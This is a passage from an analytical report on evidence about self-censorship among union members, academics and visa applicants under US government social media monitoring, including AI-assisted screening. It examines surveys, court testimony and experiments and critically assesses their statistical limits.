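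The unions' lawyers can now ask for internal documents and question officials under oath, unless the government persuades a court to limit this. The professors' lawyers used the same powers to obtain the files on Khan Suri and Öztürk. From this evidence, the unions' lawyers could learn which software the agencies used on members' accounts, what they set it to look for, and whether anyone had tested it.

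## How much people censor themselves: surveys and experiments

Before suing, the three unions asked their members whether the government's monitoring had changed what they did online. In October 2025 EFF, which represents the unions, announced the results for two of them. Among respondents who knew about the monitoring, over 60% in the auto workers' union (UAW) and over 30% in the communications workers' union (CWA) said they had changed their social media activity because of it. Among noncitizens who knew, the figures were over 80% and over 40%. UAW's complaint gives the underlying numbers and adds results for the teachers' union (AFT).

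| | UAW | CWA | AFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who answered | Over 1,000 | 223 | 1,655 |
| Already knew about the monitoring | 770 | 126 | 1,008 |
| Changed their social media activity | 471 (61%) | 41 (33%) | 332 (33%) |
| Noncitizens who already knew | 257 | 9 | 54 |
| Noncitizens who changed their activity | 217 (84%) | 4 (44%) | 43 (80%) |

The CWA's figure for noncitizens comes from nine people. Even if they were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from 14% to 79%.

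The unions asked further questions only of people who had heard of the monitoring. That is reasonable, because nobody deletes a post in response to something they don't know about. But people who had heard of it probably follow politics more closely, and post about it more, than the others. When those who had not heard of it are included, 20% of the AFT's respondents, 18% of the CWA's and under 47% of the UAW's had changed their activity.

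Selection bias is a bigger problem. The unions do not appear to have published how many members they invited, so nobody can calculate a response rate. The UAW alone has about 120,000 members in higher education, and a member who deleted an account out of fear has more reason than others to answer. If half of all noncitizen members had changed their activity, and they were four times as likely to answer as the rest, the survey would show 80%. If only a fifth had, they would have to be 16 times as likely to answer to produce the same figure. The true share could therefore be well below 80%, though a very small one is implausible.

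Fear can also bias the figures downwards. The unions say that some members stopped filling in surveys about contract negotiations because they worried that the government would find out. Such people are unlikely to volunteer for a survey about surveillance.

### What union members stopped doing

The most common change was holding back from posting, which 691 people across the three unions had done at least once. Removing posts was next (303 people), followed by deleting an account (227) and making a public account private (213). Most of the material they mentioned was criticism of the Trump administration, followed by criticism of Israel or support for Palestinians.

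In the UAW, green card holders reacted about as strongly as students: 20 of 23 green card holders had changed their activity. In the AFT, 22 of 30 had. The government has suggested in court that green card holders have no reason to worry, but most of those who answered were evidently worried.

Citizens changed their behaviour too. About half of the UAW respondents who did not identify themselves as noncitizens had done so, often to protect someone else. Across the UAW and AFT, 397 people feared that the government would scrutinise or target international students they knew. Some members, mainly citizens, instead became more active in their union.

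The complaint also describes unnamed individuals. A green card holder in the CWA deleted their X account because it held too many posts to check one by one. They also dropped Palestine from the courses they teach. A student in the UAW estimated that they had cut their online activity by about 75%. Another has not left the country since their entry visa expired, fearing that a consulate would refuse a new one because of posts supporting Palestinians. These accounts come from one side of a lawsuit, and the government has not yet had a chance to test them at trial.

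### Scholars who testified

The university associations' witnesses testified under oath at a trial. Professor Hyska, a member of the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), had drafted an opinion piece criticising the Trump administration. After seeing the video of Rümeysa Öztürk's arrest, she decided it would not be safe to publish the piece, although she had published similar criticism before. The unpublished draft became a trial exhibit.

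Professor Nickel called the same arrest "the turning point". He adopted what he described as a blanket policy of keeping his head down, which meant no protests, articles or signatures on public letters. He also cancelled a trip abroad to see his terminally ill brother, who has no other family.

The AAUP's general counsel, Veena Dubal, testified that noncitizens who used to be very active in meetings now stayed away or kept their cameras off. According to a statement filed in the case, most noncitizens at a meeting on the destruction of schools in Gaza stayed muted. The other plaintiff, the Middle East Studies Association, reported noticeably fewer submissions to its annual conference.

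Young said the evidence of a deliberate effort to chill speech met a stricter standard of proof than civil cases normally require. He didn't have to estimate how many people had fallen silent, and testimony from chosen witnesses could not have shown that. The testimony does add detail about cause to the survey evidence. Hyska and Nickel each described a sudden change after a particular arrest.

### Students, academics and journalists

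Surveys by organisations not involved in the lawsuits also found widespread self-censorship, but some of it predates the visa measures. Marc Lynch and Shibley Telhami regularly poll academic specialists on the Middle East for the *Middle East Scholars Barometer*. In a poll taken after the Hamas attack of October 2023, 82% of US-based respondents said they censored themselves when discussing Israeli-Palestinian issues professionally. A year earlier, 57% had said they felt the need to censor themselves on the Middle East generally.

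The share has barely changed since. The University of Maryland's *Iran War Deep Disconnect Between Experts and Policymakers* put it at 77% in 2026. But the question measures only whether people hold back, not how much, so the steady share doesn't show that cancelling visas made no difference. A scholar who softened one lecture in 2024 and stopped writing about Gaza altogether in 2025 would answer yes both times.

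The University of Maryland's *GVPT Professor Shibley Telhami Shares Analysis* reports that 61% of the scholars polled said they felt a greater need to censor themselves since Trump took office. The figure apparently comes from the poll described in Lynch and Telhami's *Academic Self-Censorship Under Trump*. That poll had 614 respondents and ended on 19 February 2025. The arrests began in March, so these scholars were reacting to something else, perhaps the January executive orders.

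Bright Line Watch, a group that studies the health of American democracy, surveyed 760 political scientists in late April 2025, in the weeks after the arrests, for *Threats to democracy and academic freedom after Trump’s second first 100 days*. It found that 55% said they were holding back from public communication, such as social media posts, because of their campus or the wider political situation. The figure was 78% among noncitizens, but they made up only about 2% of the sample, or fewer than 20 people.

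Bright Line Watch also asked respondents to imagine that the events since Trump's inauguration had not happened. About 30% said they would have felt freer to speak in public, fewer than the 55% who were holding back. Some of those holding back had probably been doing so for years.

Among respondents who censored themselves on any of the four kinds of communication in the survey, 64% cited fear of harassment as a reason and 48% cited fear for their careers. Three-quarters of the noncitizens in this group cited worry about immigration status, as did 2% of citizens born in the United States and 45% of naturalised citizens, even though naturalised citizens have no visas for the government to cancel.

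International students report the most caution, though in small samples. AAPI Equity Alliance's *Run, Don’t Come* reports that 86% of those surveyed by Stop AAPI Hate, a group that campaigns against anti-Asian discrimination, had changed or restricted their social media presence. The survey covered 87 students at 36 institutions, according to VnExpress' *Most international students fear for visa status in the US*, so the 86% is about 75 people.

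International House, a residence for students and scholars in Berkeley, surveyed its 600 residents in 2026 and received just over 120 responses. Nearly nine in ten international students said they were less willing to speak up in class or on social media about immigration, global conflict or US regulations, according to The PIE News' *US politics drives international student self-censorship* (2026). Yet 68% of respondents felt safe sharing their views inside the house, even with people who disagreed. Their caution therefore seems to depend on who might be listening, though the survey doesn't distinguish fear of officials from fear of classmates.

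No comparable survey of foreign journalists appears to exist. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2025) warned that a plan to shorten journalists' visas to 240 days, or 90 for Chinese nationals, would let the government "trade access for compliance in reporting", but that was a prediction about a different rule. Online presence reviews for journalists began only in October 2026, so there has been little time to measure their effect.

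The reviews mainly affect applicants who are still abroad, but surveys have largely missed them, so the evidence comes from a handful of interviews. The Christian Science Monitor's *‘Someone is watching’* includes an interview with Mr Blackman, a Barbadian student who had a place on a pharmacy course at the University of Massachusetts. He deleted his X and Facebook accounts after learning by email that his visa application was on hold, but still worried about blog posts he had written in support of Black Lives Matter.

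### Studies of what people do

All these surveys rely on people's own accounts of what they did and why. Mistaken memories or a wish to make a political point can distort those accounts. Records of behaviour avoid these problems but are harder to get.

*Chilling Effects* (2016), by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney, compared traffic to Wikipedia articles on sensitive subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed how widely American agencies were collecting data online. Visits fell. ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, cites this result in a warning about visa screening. The readers did not know they were being studied, so they had no reason to exaggerate. But the fall could also reflect other changes, such as fading public interest in a subject, and looking up an article in private is different from posting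 an opinion under one's own name.

In an experiment reported in *Under Surveillance* (2016), communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some participants that the government might be monitoring their online activity, then asked all of them how willing they would be to comment on a news story about American air strikes. The reminder reduced willingness to comment most among people who believed that others disagreed with them and who thought the surveillance was justified. Because she assigned the reminder at random, earlier differences between the groups are unlikely to explain its effect. But participants risked nothing, and the study measured only what they said they would do. A Citizen Lab survey cited by EFF also measured stated intentions. In that survey, 62% said they would be less likely to write about certain topics if they knew that the government was watching.

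In early 2025, US agencies began checking research documents and grant applications for forbidden words such as "diversity", "transgender" and "climate change". *Science under Threat* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) examines how economists responded. The researchers could study this quickly because economists circulate drafts before formal publication.

The researchers compared economists at universities that depend heavily on the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal funder, with economists at universities that depend on it less. If the words became rarer in both groups, that could reflect fashion or general anxiety, but a larger drop in the first group would show the effect of having more at stake. The study found that use of the words fell sharply among economists at the more dependent universities, especially in writing on gender, race and the environment.

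This evidence comes closest to testing automated screening, because the penalty depended on words that a simple search can find. The threat was also real, since the NSF had cancelled or suspended 1,996 grants by January 2026. But the economists feared losing money, while a visa applicant fears being kept out of the country. Some economists may also have kept their subject and replaced only the word, which would leave readers with the same findings in blander language.

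Nobody appears to have run a similar study on visa or employer screening, although the State Department has made one possible. It extended mandatory reviews to H-1B workers more than three months before trainees, so during that time H-1B workers faced reviews and trainees did not. Researchers could ask volunteers from both groups to share copies of their accounts, then compare how much each group had posted and deleted. Counting public posts would not work, because the rule makes people open their profiles, so some would appear to post more.

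### Job applicants

There is much less evidence on job applicants. The survey cited by BetaNews found that many people hide posts from employers, but it doesn't show that they decide not to write them. No study appears to have followed job applicants to see whether they delete posts, or compared people who expect a commercial check with people who do not.

Bright Line Watch's figure for career worries suggests that fear of employers contributes to self-censorship, though its respondents were university teachers, most of whom already had jobs. Job applicants know less than visa applicants about how they will be screened, because they seldom know whether a recruiter will look at their posts or what that recruiter dislikes. This uncertainty could make them more careful than a published rule would, or they could ignore a risk they never see.

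Withdrawing from social media can also hurt people professionally. The CWA member who deleted their X account works in a field where people build portfolios online. They also made their Instagram account, which had many followers, private, and they believe both steps hurt their chances of finding work. An AFT member who studies international law gave up the X account they had used to meet other academics.

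### Doubts about chilling effects

Two American legal scholars have argued that judges rely on chilling effects without good evidence of how large they are: Leslie Kendrick in *Speech, Intent, and the Chilling Effect* (2013) and Suneal Bedi in *The Myth of the Chilling Effect* (2021). Their doubts apply to much of the evidence from 2025 and 2026. The surveys count people who say they changed their behavior, usually without measuring what they posted before. Respondents also have to judge why they changed, and someone who was already tired of X may blame the government for a decision they would have made anyway.

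Some of the self-censorship may also be what the government legitimately wants, such as when a person deletes praise for a bombing. The union surveys suggest that this is not typical, since respondents mostly mentioned criticism of officials and of Israel. But respondents were describing their own posts, and an outsider might have described some of them differently.

Penney's *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022) argues that people conform to what they think others expect of them, as well as weighing the risk of a legal penalty. This would explain why naturalised citizens and native-born union members censor themselves even when they face little legal risk. But the theory is harder to disprove, because almost any change in behaviour can count as conformity.

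Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, gives another reason why the evidence looks weak. She wrote on the legal blog Balkinization that chill is a restraint "administered by the speaker themselves out of fear". Unlike a censor, whose order a court can read, someone who never publishes an article usually leaves no record. Hyska's draft is a rare exception. Douek adds that people who are afraid to speak are often also afraid to sue.

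Her argument explains why researchers may undercount people who stay silent, but it doesn't show how many they miss. A court can find a plan to frighten people unlawful without knowing whether it silenced 30% or 80% of them, but an official deciding whether the benefits of screening justify its harms needs to know.

### How caution changes what screeners see

Some advice to visa applicants encourages them to delete political posts before they apply, which leaves officers less to see. In Singapore Management University's *US social media screening for visas*, Tracy Loh, a lecturer in communication, suggests removing posts critical of US policy and sharing safe material such as personal celebrations. She expects officers to scroll at random and not to search for deleted posts, but warns against hidden or fake accounts. *Government Scrutiny of Digital Footprint and Social Media*, from NAFSA,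 an association of international educators, recommends that universities teach students to manage their online presence.

The union surveys show the same thing under the rule on public profiles. Across the three unions, 36 people had made a private account public because of the monitoring, and 35 of them had also restricted what others could see of their views or activity, leaving less for the government to see on the newly public profiles.

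Deleting everything is also risky, because officers in the Harvard pilot had instructions to treat a missing online presence as a possible sign of evasiveness. Blackman's accounts are gone, but the visa form requires every username from the past five years. If he lists his two, the officer will find that the accounts no longer exist, and if he omits them, he has given a false answer. Ana's cleaned-up account could also look like concealment if the officer finds her in a newspaper photograph of the march.

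As more harmless people make their accounts private, a private account becomes weaker evidence that its owner is a threat. If fear made harmless people as likely as real threats to do this, officers could not use privacy settings to tell the two groups apart.

Deletion may also make flagged posts less useful, depending on who deletes. Suppose 50 dangerous applicants and 10,000 harmless ones have posts that software would flag, so about one flagged applicant in 200 is dangerous. The table shows two possible outcomes, again with made-up numbers.

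| Who deletes the posts | Dangerous people flagged | Harmless people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 | 10,000 | 1 in 201 |
| 90% of dangerous people, half of harmless people | 5 | 5,000 | 1 in 1,001 |
| No dangerous people, half of harmless people | 50 | 5,000 | 1 in 101 |

If dangerous people are more careful than others, officers read half as many files and find a tenth as many threats. If they are careless or want attention, other people's deletions make the flags more accurate. No published data show which case is closer to the truth. In both cases, 5,000 harmless people have deleted something they were entitled to say, and an agency that counts only its flags would miss this.

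### Whether AI adds to the fear

EFF lawyer Lisa Femia argues that AI lets the government watch people on a scale that human readers could not manage, and that the chilling effect is "equally massive". Her claim about scale is plausible, but her claim about the chilling effect is an inference, because none of the surveys measured the effect of AI separately. The definition of monitoring that the unions showed their members did not mention AI. The timing doesn't separate the effect of AI from that of the case against Mahmoud Khalil either, because Axios reported the AI-assisted reviews on 6 March 2025 and Rubio signed his finding against Khalil two days later.

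One UAW member on a student visa said they had learned of the reported AI monitoring from the news. They removed their likes from Instagram posts by Palestinian-led news sources and deleted tweets from a private account that did not carry their real name. These precautions guard against a very thorough search, which software is more likely to carry out than a busy officer. Other members described arrests, visa renewals and the need to disclose usernames, which would frighten people even if no agency had any software.

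There are reasons to expect AI to affect how much people censor themselves. USCIS checked only a small fraction of its applicants in fiscal year 2025, so someone who expected only human readers could reasonably think nobody would reach their posts. Someone who believes that software reads everything has to worry as much about a joke from four years ago as about yesterday's article. People also fear mistakes. A student in the CWA held back comments because they thought the government would wrongly label them a terrorist for supporting Palestinian rights. If applicants trusted software to understand context better than a hurried officer, though, AI could make them less afraid.

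An experiment could test whether screening by software makes visa applicants censor themselves more than screening by an officer does. Researchers would recruit people who plan to apply for visas and randomly give each person one of two notices. One would say that an officer may look at their accounts, and the other that software will read every post and pass some to an officer. Both would describe the same possible consequences. With participants' permission, the researchers would then record what they deleted or hid over the following weeks. If 30% of the first group and 40% of the second deleted or hid something, about 360 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.
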